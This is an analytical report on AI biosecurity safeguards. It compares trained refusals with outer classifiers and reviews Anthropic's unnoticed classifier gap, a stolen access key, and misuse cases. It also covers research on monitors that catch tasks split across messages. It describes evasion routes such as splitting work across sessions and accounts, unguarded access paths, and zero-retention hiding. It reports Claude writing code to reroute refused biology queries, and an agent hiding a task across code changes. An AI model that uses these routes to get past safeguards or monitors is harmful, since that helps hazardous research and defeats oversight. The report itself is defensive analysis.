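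A model's refusals can also improve while its name stays the same. The version of Grok 4.6 that LatchBio reported on in September did much better than the versions LatchBio had tested before. Its refusals came mostly from the model itself.

SecureBio gives two reasons to keep both the classifiers and the model's trained refusals. A jailbreak may get past the classifiers, and a company may disable them for trusted users. The second reason seems stronger, since a jailbreak that gets past the classifiers may also get past the refusals. If a malicious person gains access to a trusted user's account where the classifiers are disabled, only the model's refusals can stop an answer while it is being written.

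### What OpenAI's outer checks add

In production, most blocks come from OpenAI's two-stage check, a fast classifier followed by a safety reasoner. According to the system card for GPT-6 Astra, the first stage uses more than one kind of classifier, including one that reads the model's activations and an updated version of the topic classifier from older models. A flag from any of them sends the conversation to the reasoner. This should raise recall, and the extra false alarms use only some extra computing, because the reasoner still decides whether to block.

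OpenAI describes the reasoner as similar to GPT-OSS Safeguard, which is a little worrying because that open model caught only 8 of the 33 concealed hazards in LatchBio's test. But OpenAI trained its own version for this task, and the check also covers the model's response, whereas LatchBio gave the open model only the request.

OpenAI has to train and tune the activation classifiers separately for each model, because the patterns they detect differ between models. Unlike a word list, an activation classifier doesn't keep working when a company replaces the model behind it. Part of the outer layer is therefore new at every release and could get worse in the same way that the refusals did.

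OpenAI also deliberately makes its outer checks stricter than the model's trained refusals. The checks block some dual-use help that the model is not trained to refuse, such as troubleshooting that would make risky laboratory work easier. Without the checks, the model would give this help even if its refusals worked exactly as intended. A company that replaced such checks with refusals would therefore need to retrain the model to refuse more requests, and would then have more trouble loosening the restrictions for vetted biologists.

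OpenAI trained a second, more cautious boundary into GPT-6 Astra. With that boundary on, the model scored 0.977 out of 1 for safe answers on a wider set of dual-use prompts, but the service's code still decides when to switch the boundary on.

### How good refusals look on their own

OpenAI also tests its models without the outer filters. The first three rows below come from ordinary test prompts, some taken from real traffic, and the last row comes from jailbreaks that other models generated.

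| Test of the model alone | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe biology requests answered safely | 95.8% | 94.3% | 99.8% |
| Dual-use biology requests answered safely | 92.6% | 91.1% | 97.0% |
| Benign biology requests not over-refused | 91.7% | 98.9% | 97.8% |
| Severe biology jailbreaks refused | 12.1% | 10.3% | 98.2% |

GPT-5.6 Sol handled 94.3% of the severe requests safely but refused only 10.3% of the jailbreaks. A good score on plain requests evidently doesn't predict how well a model resists jailbreaks. The comparison exaggerates the difference, because the attacking models had practised on earlier GPT models and the jailbreak set includes prompts designed to beat those models.

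GPT-6 Astra's score of 98.2% is the best evidence so far that training can make refusals hard to break. Half of the jailbreaks came from an attacking model that OpenAI had kept out of the training, so Astra can't simply have memorised that half. But the jailbreaks are a fixed set, built to defeat Astra's predecessors. OpenAI reports that Astra also improved on earlier models in a harder test, in which an attacker adapts to each answer over several messages. A model passes that test only if it resists every attempt the attacker is allowed.

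The cheaper models in the same family refused fewer of the severe biology jailbreaks, with GPT-6 Sol refusing 81.3% and GPT-6 Luna 73.0%. Luna's miss rate of 27% is 15 times Astra's 1.8%. OpenAI says some of Luna's higher scores may reflect a general tendency to refuse requests, including legitimate ones. The cheaper models presumably know less biology, which reduces the danger, but a company that judged its refusals by its best model would still overestimate how well its other models are protected.

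OpenAI published Astra's figures in September 2026. Less than two months later, SecureBio received an early variant of the next Astra that refused 2.1% of requests on a task where its predecessor had refused all of them. The 2.1% can't be compared directly with the earlier 99.8% because the two tests are different. Still, the excellent figures for one version did not predict the low refusal rate in the next.

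Developers usually guard against this kind of surprise with regression testing, which means rerunning old tests on new versions. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra this way with previously known jailbreaks and found no material decline. Regression testing can only detect the loss of behaviour that someone has already written a test for, which is a good reason to let outsiders bring their own tests.

### Eleven months without classifiers at Anthropic

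AI companies pay many people to talk to their models and judge the answers, and use those judgements in training. Anthropic first deployed a model with its blocking classifiers in May 2025. From then until April 2026, the classifiers did not work on the platforms its contractors used to talk to models and judge their answers. About 50,000 people had access, and they produced around 133 million exchanges.

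Anthropic disclosed the gap on 14 August 2026 in the August edition of its *Risk Report* (2026). The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) attributes the gap to a setting meant only for internal use. The setting disabled logging as well as blocking, so Anthropic's reviewers received no record of flagged messages and could find them afterwards only by searching the full transcripts.

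Outside vendors had vetted the contractors. Anthropic concedes that many of them could not have screened out even the less well-resourced kind of attacker it worries about, and that before April 2026 such an attacker could probably have got a job, for instance as a red-teamer. The great majority of the contractors could hold open-ended conversations with a model, not just rate a fixed set of answers.

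Anthropic's written policy was much stricter than its practice. The February edition of its *Risk Report* (2026), written while the gap was open, lists the classifiers and the manual vetting of users exempt from them among its protections. But tens of thousands of people had an exemption that nobody had decided to give them. The report put the risk from known kinds of chemical and biological weapons at "very low but not negligible". Anthropic now writes that the February edition "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface", and has raised its rating for that period to low.

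The absence of flags should have been a clue. Anthropic's newest classifiers refuse about one request in 2,000 on live traffic. At that rate, 133 million exchanges would have produced roughly 66,000 blocks, and platforms that employ red-teamers should produce more than average. An alarm for any platform that reports no blocks for a week could have revealed the problem in May 2025. The one-in-2,000 rate comes from a later system and different traffic, but even if the estimate is a hundred times too high, a count of zero would still be odd.

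#### What the later review found

Anthropic had kept the transcripts and later used Claude Sonnet 5 to read every message people had sent during the eleven months and flag harmful biological content.

| Transcripts flagged as high-risk | Number |
|---|---|
| From Anthropic's own teams | 757 |
| From deliberate red-teaming | 378 |
| Others | 62 |
| Total | 1,197 |

Staff read all 62 other transcripts and a random sample of 30 red-teaming transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, although a handful of conversations were potentially dual-use. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short.

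This is good evidence against the worst case, a contractor who openly and repeatedly asked for help with a weapon. If Sonnet 5 catches 90% of hazardous conversations and its misses are independent, it would miss both of two such conversations only 1% of the time. But its misses on one person's conversations are probably related, since somebody who disguises one request well is likely to disguise them all. Sonnet 5 also searched only what people had typed, so it could have missed a request that looks harmless until one reads the answer.

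The red-teaming transcripts are harder to clear, because an impostor would have wanted a red-teaming job as an excuse to ask hazardous questions. Assuming that the 30 transcripts came from the 378 that Sonnet 5 had flagged, finding no concerning ones in the sample is compatible, at 95% confidence, with as many as 34 in the whole group. Reading all 378 would have removed the sampling error, but it might not have shown whether any red-teamer was an impostor, since honest and dishonest red-teamers can write the same prompts.

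People who want to build a biological weapon are so rare that a search among 50,000 paid contractors would most likely have found nothing, however wide the gap was. The clean result therefore mostly reflects how few attackers there are, and is weak evidence of what would have happened if one had been hired.

For eleven months, trained refusals were the only check that could stop an answer on these platforms, but the episode provides even less evidence about them. The review counted hazardous requests, and nobody has published how many of them the models declined. Some of the contractors may have been using models whose refusal training was unfinished, because contractors' judgements are used in training. In Anthropic's 2025 comparison, an older model's refusals stopped only about one in eight of the attacks that would otherwise have worked, though newer models probably do better.

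#### A stolen key and other silent failures

In April 2026 an outsider tipped off Anthropic about a second problem on the same platforms. Anthropic confirmed that a few contractors had exploited a flaw to obtain an access key and had used models outside their assigned work. This access remained available for several weeks and, for about two of them, included Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, without blocking classifiers for biology. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it, and The Next Web reports that nobody took the model's parameters or reached customer data.

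The commentator thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, is less troubled by the original mistake than by how long such mistakes last and how much traffic they affect. If somebody boasts of having got around the classifiers, thezvi thinks there is a good chance that the person used a route where they do not run and didn't need a jailbreak. Bug bounties can't detect this, because they test classifiers that are running, and none were running for contractors on the feedback platforms.

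Anthropic wrote that the discovery pointed to "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". The same document includes one other case, in which, as thezvi recounts, Anthropic had set up filters to keep certain research transcripts out of its training data, but the filters removed none of them for several generations of models before anyone noticed. Those transcripts had nothing to do with weapons, but the failure was of the same kind. People believed the existing code was running, and its output looked the same as if there had been nothing to catch.

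Anthropic has since been working on controls to prevent its employees from accidentally running agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools) with weaker protections than intended, which it describes in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. It also says it publishes such failures partly so that other developers will look for the same gaps. When the disclosure appeared, The Next Web noted that no rival had published anything comparable about its own safeguards. This is more likely because rivals are less open than because their safeguards have no gaps.

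### Why totals conceal both failures

When refusals went missing at OpenAI and classifiers did not run at Anthropic, the overall figures for each service would have looked almost normal.

Suppose a filter catches 95% of the hazardous requests it reads, but 1% of requests take a route where it does not run. The share it catches overall is

0.99 × 95% ≈ 94%

The filter catches nothing sent through an unprotected route, but nobody would notice if this lowered the monthly catch rate by one percentage point.

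The loss of refusals is nearly as well hidden. Suppose that a model refuses every hazardous request and the same filter reads everything. Together they stop 100%. If the refusals then fall to 2.1%, the filter still stops 95%, and the model refuses 2.1% of what the filter misses, so the total is

95% + 5% × 2.1% ≈ 95.1%

The model has lost almost all of its trained refusals, but the service's total block rate has fallen by about five points. On SecureBio's benchmark, the filter caught everything, so the total didn't fall. The filter makes the service safer, but it also hides how rarely the model refuses on its own.

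Each layer therefore needs to be tested without the other. For refusals, that means running every new version of the model with the classifiers off, on questions the developer didn't choose. OpenAI also goes some way towards this. In jailbreak testing of GPT-6 Astra, it told outside red-teamers which stage of its safeguards had blocked a request, so they could tell a refusal by the model from a block by the outer filters.

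Testing the code is simpler in principle than testing refusals, because it requires no biologists and no judgement about borderline answers. An engineer can write a harmless message that the filter is set to block, send it through every route by which people reach the model, and confirm that the filter blocks it and that a record of the block arrives. This requires a complete list of routes, and the February edition of Anthropic's report suggests that compiling one is the difficult part, because the company's understanding of where the risk lay did not include the feedback platforms.

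OpenAI openly states that a separate monitor, which watches for agents that overstep their instructions, does not cover Astra in one of its developer interfaces. Customers can plan around this gap because it is published, unlike the one at Anthropic, which nobody knew about.

### When the user controls the code

A developer cannot enforce outer safeguards on an open-weight model. A company that hosts the model online can add classifiers and ban accounts, but anyone can download the parameters and run them without either. The remaining safeguards are the model's trained refusals and any filtering of its training data.

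These models' refusals are fairly weak, as no open-weight model in BioTIER refused even half of the hazardous prompts. A little further training also easily removes them. In O'Brien and colleagues' experiments, even training on Wikipedia text undid one safeguard added after pretraining, so a user could accidentally weaken a model's safeguards while adapting it for a harmless purpose.

OpenAI's tests suggest that a model can lose its refusals without losing much of its ability in biology, which makes their removal a greater concern. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI compared the released model with a "helpful-only" version, which does not refuse, on three tests of predicting the results of biological experiments. The helpful-only version did slightly worse on the first test (0.35 against 0.40) and slightly better on the second (0.45 against 0.42) and third (12.58 against 13.13, where lower is better).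 An outsider without OpenAI's training data and other advantages might use a cruder method that does more damage.

The danger of an open-weight model then depends mainly on what it can do. In April 2026, SecureBio compared early versions of GPT-5.5 with leading open and closed models and found that GPT-5.5 was the best or among the top few on its tests of expert biological knowledge. The strongest help with biology was therefore mostly available from models whose developers could still put filters around them. This protection is temporary, because open-weight models keep improving and nobody can add a filter to a copy already on someone's computer.

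Mistakes in a published open-weight model are also permanent. OpenAI could replace the early variant of GPT-6.2 Astra before its public release, and Anthropic could close a leaking route the day it learned of it. If a developer publishes an open-weight model and then discovers that its refusals disappeared in the last round of training, it can publish a corrected version, but people who prefer the first one can keep it. The developer's last chance to find the fault is before publication, by testing the model with no filters running and after some further training of the kind users will do.

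## Hazardous work divided across messages, sessions and accounts

Filters and refusals can work as intended and still let a hazardous project through if each message looks like ordinary science. The composition argument predicts this, since harmless parts can add up to a harmful whole, but companies had published almost nothing about whether it happens in biology on a real service. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) provides some evidence. It covers misuse the company found on its own platform between December 2025 and August 2026, including five cases in biology.

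### Five biology cases

In all five cases, scientists or services acting for them got around the controls that block access to Claude in certain countries. Anthropic withholds the names of the countries and institutions and does not claim that any of the scientists meant harm.

| Work | What the classifiers did | What the rest of the account revealed |
|---|---|---|
| Grant application for research that could make a virus more dangerous | Blocked every request | A military institute would do the work; a platform sent refused requests to another company's model |
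| Weeks of planning for experiments on a virus | Kept the work to two weak models | The researcher concealed their location and probably had real samples |
| Grant application for research on a family of viruses | Let it through | More than a dozen unrelated customers shared the account |
| Design of molecules based on toxins, for medicine | Let most of it through | A state-supported programme was behind the work |
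| Redesign of toxins for a national programme | Let most of it through | The researcher asked for vague descriptions in progress reports |

The classifiers did best on the first grant application, blocking every request connected with it in May 2026. Anthropic investigated further because the application presented the research as civilian but placed it at a military institute. Investigators found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists covert access to Claude. Its developers had built a fallback that sent the requests Claude refused to a competitor's model.

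Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator returned within days. The developers then changed the platform to send biology questions directly to more permissive models. Claude wrote much of the code for this because the developers described it as a fix for over-refusal. A request like that is about software, so it contains no biology for a classifier to detect. The research also continued, and Claude helped edit documents about the results.

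The researcher planning virus experiments exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks, all with Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5. Anthropic counts it as a success that the researcher used only these models, because the classifiers on its stronger models block this kind of work. It estimates that the two weaker models gave limited, mostly clerical help. Anthropic's point about the classifiers is fair, but the weaker models' own refusals did not end the project, and the models' limited knowledge of biology was the public's main protection here. Haiku 4.5 also refused fewer than half of the hazardous prompts in BioTIER.

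Another scientist got much stronger help from Opus 5, which drafted a whole grant application in about an hour, including the central hypothesis, experimental design and statistical plans. The classifiers allowed it because the research was dual-use and had a plausible beneficial aim. Writing a grant application is far from making a weapon, but this speed is a problem for any defence that relies on watching accounts for weeks. Even a review the next day can lead to a ban only after the scientist has the document.

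The two toxin projects went largely unimpeded because Anthropic built the classifier to keep novices from making known weapons that could cause a catastrophe. These users were experts designing new molecules, largely with medical aims. One user wrote quarterly progress reports with Claude and told it to keep the descriptions of the toxins vague. That request isn't hazardous in itself, and becomes a warning sign only alongside the rest of the account's activity.

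Anthropic banned the accounts behind both toxin projects for using Claude from an unsupported region. Its written rules plainly prohibit such use, so the company could act without deciding what the research was for.

Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable, so they don't show how common such work is. In a separate sweep, it searched 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions and found roughly 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. The share of innocent work would presumably be far higher among all biologists, since this sweep started from institutions the company already distrusts.

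### Refusals when the work arrives in pieces

The most direct statement about refusals comes from a case involving malware rather than biology. An Iranian operator used free accounts to build phishing pages and spyware. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests, but Anthropic reports that its safeguards "performed less consistently" when the operator split the work across later, smaller sessions. Anthropic gives no refusal rate for the fragments, so the size of the drop is unknown. Some drop is to be expected, because many of the fragments were ordinary web-development jobs.

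A group in Yemen used Claude to write guidance software for rockets and missiles, and similarly split the work over many sessions so that none revealed the full purpose. The safeguards blocked many of its requests but not all. The weapons were conventional, and the one field test that Anthropic knows of appears to have failed.

Sometimes a conversation contains no sign of the harm. The operator of a network of dating apps had Claude play thousands of invented people, who exchanged about 2.36 million messages with users in two weeks. The instructions read like those for an ordinary role-playing app, and Claude stayed in character in effectively every exchange that Anthropic sampled. Better refusal training would do little to prevent this unless the model also refused honest role-play. The fraud is obvious to someone who can see the whole operation, including its promise that every match is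 human.

### Remembering what a user asked before

A monitor that can see earlier messages has more information to work with. In *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) measured how much this helps when one person spreads a task over many separate conversations. They took difficult biology and cybersecurity questions that well-guarded models refuse, and had a language model split each into smaller questions. For comparison, they also split questions from the WMDP benchmark, which the same models almost always answer. A detector then had to distinguish fragments of the refused questions from fragments of the WMDP questions.

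Llama Guard 3, an older version of Meta's open classifier, had an AUC of only 0.60 on single fragments, not much better than the 0.50 expected from guessing. Training it on examples of both kinds raised this to 0.76. The higher score somewhat overstates how well the classifier would work in practice, because a company won't usually have examples made in exactly the way its next attacker makes them.

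Brown and colleagues then added memory to the detector. The trained classifier scores every message a user sends, and the system stores up to 30 of the highest-scoring ones. When a new message arrives, a model evaluates the stored messages together to assess whether the user, rather than the message, appears harmful.

| Model making the judgement | AUC, single messages | AUC, with the user's stored messages |
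|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, after training on examples | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| Llama 3 70B, a larger general model | 0.71 | 0.86 |

The larger model gained far more from the history. A likely reason is that using the history requires working out what thirty small questions have in common, which a small classifier may not be able to do. Adding memory to a weak monitor will therefore probably not help much.

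The test was also harder than live traffic because the "harmless" fragments came from a benchmark of weapons-related knowledge, so they resembled the harmful ones more closely than a typical student's questions would. But it was easier in that the simulated users had sent at most 400 messages. False positives rose considerably for every classifier when only a small share of a harmful user's messages were harmful. Storing the most suspicious messages instead of the latest ones keeps months of ordinary questions from pushing out old evidence, but it only partly solves the problem.

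### Reading one long conversation

In *Monitoring Decomposition Attacks in LLMs with Lightweight Sequential Monitors* (2025), Yueh-Han Chen and colleagues proposed a simpler monitor that rereads the conversation so far each time a message arrives. In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026), Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi compared several monitors on 582 harmful tasks from the 2025 paper, each split into three to thirteen requests, and on 583 harmless ones. A language model, playing an assistant, carried out the requests with simulated tools such as email and web search.

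Each monitor gave a suspicion score from 1 to 10 as the conversation went on and raised a flag once the score reached a threshold. The researchers chose thresholds that flagged at most 10% of the harmless conversations. They counted the first flag as well timed if it came between the assistant's first harmful step and the step that completed the task.

| What the monitor reads and judges | AUC | Harmful conversations flagged | First flag at the right time |
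|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant's latest message alone | 0.90 | 78% | 33% |
| The whole history, judging the tasks together | 0.96 | 96% | 17% |
| The whole history, judging the assistant's latest action | 0.95 | 94% | 43% |
| Passages quoted from the history by another model | 0.95 | 93% | 50% |

Reading the conversation history cut the share of missed conversations from 22% to about 4%. The single-message monitor still caught 78%, which is surprisingly high and much better than Llama Guard 3 did on isolated fragments. This is probably because the tasks involve things like stealing passwords, and by the end the assistant is often doing something plainly wrong that a monitor can recognise from that step alone. A biology project may never reach such a step in the chat, because the harmful part happens in a laboratory, so the 78% figure is likely too optimistic for biology.

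Almost all the badly timed flags came too early, often on preparatory steps. Pramod and colleagues count these as failures because stopping someone before there is evidence against them is hard to justify. A team guarding against biological weapons would not need such a strict standard, because it can respond to an early flag by sending the account to a reviewer without blocking anything.

With most of the models tested, monitors that judged the assistant's actions also flagged between 28% and 48% of the conversations in which it immediately refused the harmful request. The researchers treat these as false positives because nothing harmful happened. But refused requests are useful for account review. Anthropic discovered the platform with the fallback model by investigating requests that its classifier had already blocked.

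A monitor with access to more history may still miss a divided task. Pramod and colleagues cite an experiment by Hills and colleagues (2026) in which an AI agent spread a hidden task over several changes to a program. Monitors given more of the history missed the task, and only one that kept a running record of suspicious signs caught it.

One model wrote all the conversations in the study, and none of the requests came from a real attacker. The researchers warn against treating high AUC figures as evidence that a monitor is ready for live traffic.

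### False alarms and computing cost

A 10% false positive rate is far too high for blocking. A monitor at that setting could flag 100,000 of every million harmless conversations, compared with about 500 for the latest version of Anthropic's classifiers. If the monitor were set to match the classifiers' rate, its recall would fall below 96%, probably well below. Such monitors are more useful for choosing which accounts need a slower, closer check, provided that most of the 100,000 flagged conversations never reach a human reviewer.

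Rereading is also expensive. If a conversation has n messages of equal length, a monitor that reads each message once reads n in total. One that rereads everything at each step reads

1 + 2 + … + n = n(n + 1) ÷ 2

In a conversation of 72 messages, a monitor that rereads the whole history after every message reads 2,628 messages instead of 72, or more than 36 times as much text. The difference is usually smaller, because a monitor needn't run after every message. Small models can also do much of the monitoring. In Pramod and colleagues' tests, monitors that read the history kept an AUC of at least 0.90 on the split-up tasks, even with a model of 2 billion parameters. That seems to conflict with Brown and colleagues' finding that small classifiers gain little from memory, but the password-stealing tasks are easier to recognise than fragments of expert biology.

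The 30-message store avoids most of the rereading. It adds one model call per new message, and the stored text stops growing after 30 messages. Anthropic's exchange classifier also reads an answer in the context of its conversation, but it doesn't connect separate conversations.

### Histories that no company can assemble

All of this assumes that a company can tell which messages come from the same person. Brown and colleagues state this assumption openly, and Anthropic's cases show that it often fails. The malware operator worked through 16 separate organisations on the platform, each with a single user. By contrast, more than a dozen customers shared the account that produced a grant application in an hour, and they had sent tens of thousands of messages through it within days. A monitor reading that account's history would mix one person's virology with other people's unrelated questions,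 and might attribute the combination to any of them.

Under an arrangement called zero data retention, the provider doesn't keep a customer's messages after answering them. Companies with confidential data have good reasons to want this. A classifier can still check messages while the model is answering, but the provider can't go back and review the past month's messages. The platform serving life scientists used such an arrangement to hide what its users were asking. Anthropic learned how the platform worked partly because the platform's developers also used Claude through other accounts, where the arrangement didn't apply. After the bans, the scientists continued to reach Claude through partners that offered zero retention.

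A provider also cannot see what happens on other companies' services. Once the platform had sent a refused question to a competitor, Anthropic could no longer track it. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, notes that Anthropic has not said which model received these questions or whether it answered. Anthropic shared its findings with the affected AI companies, which can search their own records if they keep them and are willing to look. Tom Inglesby, director of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, credited Anthropic with catching and publishing the cases but called it bad news that the effort was voluntary.

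Anthropic concludes from the toxin cases that "a classifier cannot simultaneously enable benefit and prevent harm" where expert work is dual-use and the user's intent is hidden. It wants to offer its most capable biology help only to users it has vetted, and to keep enough data to detect misuse by everyone else. Vetting would partly solve the identity problem by linking a user's history to a known institution, but users could still get the same answers from a competitor that doesn't vet them.

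### Legitimate scientists or weapons developers

The five cases may not have been misuse. Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, told Gounder that the pathogens involved already circulate in parts of the world and threaten public health, so studying them "is not suspicious on its own". A link to a military institute does not imply a weapons programme either, since the US military also pays for research on infectious diseases that could affect its troops. Another expert, whom Gounder does not name, considers the cases consistent with legitimate researchers wanting the same help that their American and European colleagues get.

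The secrecy is ambiguous for the same reason. Hidden locations and false accounts could be signs of a weapons programme, as Koblentz accepts. But Anthropic's country block gives every scientist in a blocked country a reason to hide, so it causes some of the behaviour that looks suspicious.

Others who read the report before publication took a more serious view. In Volz's New York Times article, *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, Andrew Weber, a former US assistant secretary of defense, called the cases "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using AI. Susan Monarez, a microbiologist who briefly led the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, said the cases supported concerns that bad actors were covertly using AI to improve their chances of building dangerous pathogens.

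Weber's description goes further than the published evidence. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, told Volz that the company doesn't know "if the research was meant to be weaponised". The headline's "blocked" also overstates the classifiers' success, because they let through most or all of the work in three of the five cases. Outsiders can't settle the matter either, because Anthropic has withheld the names they would need to check.

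To judge whether research belongs to a weapons programme, Koblentz would look at the scientist's publications, the institution's affiliations, the funding and other evidence that the country has such a programme. A chat history contains this kind of evidence only by chance, if at all, so monitoring a whole account usually can't reveal what the research is for. It can reveal that a set of harmless-looking requests belongs to one hazardous line of research, which no single-message check can do. That is enough to justify asking the user a question or limiting what the model will help with, but it is much weaker grounds for an accusation.

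### The cost to privacy

Pramod and colleagues describe a monitor as "a surveillance mechanism over user interactions". A biologist's record could include unpublished results and a rival's manuscript under review, and another user's might include months of questions about an illness. People who know that the company keeps and rereads their conversations may ask less, or move to a service that promises not to read them.

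Companies may also use the records they keep for other purposes. The vague progress reports were discovered because somebody read them, and Anthropic writes that researchers "inadvertently disclose secrets" of defensive value, which could inform policy and, in extreme cases, law enforcement. Governments would want that information, but collecting it goes well beyond blocking dangerous answers, and a foreign laboratory doing legitimate work could reasonably object.

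Storing only a user's suspicious messages would reveal much less about them than keeping a complete log, but it could mislead reviewers by leaving out the ordinary questions that put those messages in context. A vaccine researcher's 30 most alarming messages out of 400 may look a lot like a weapons developer's, so a reviewer would need a way to see more messages, or to ask the researcher, before suspending the account.
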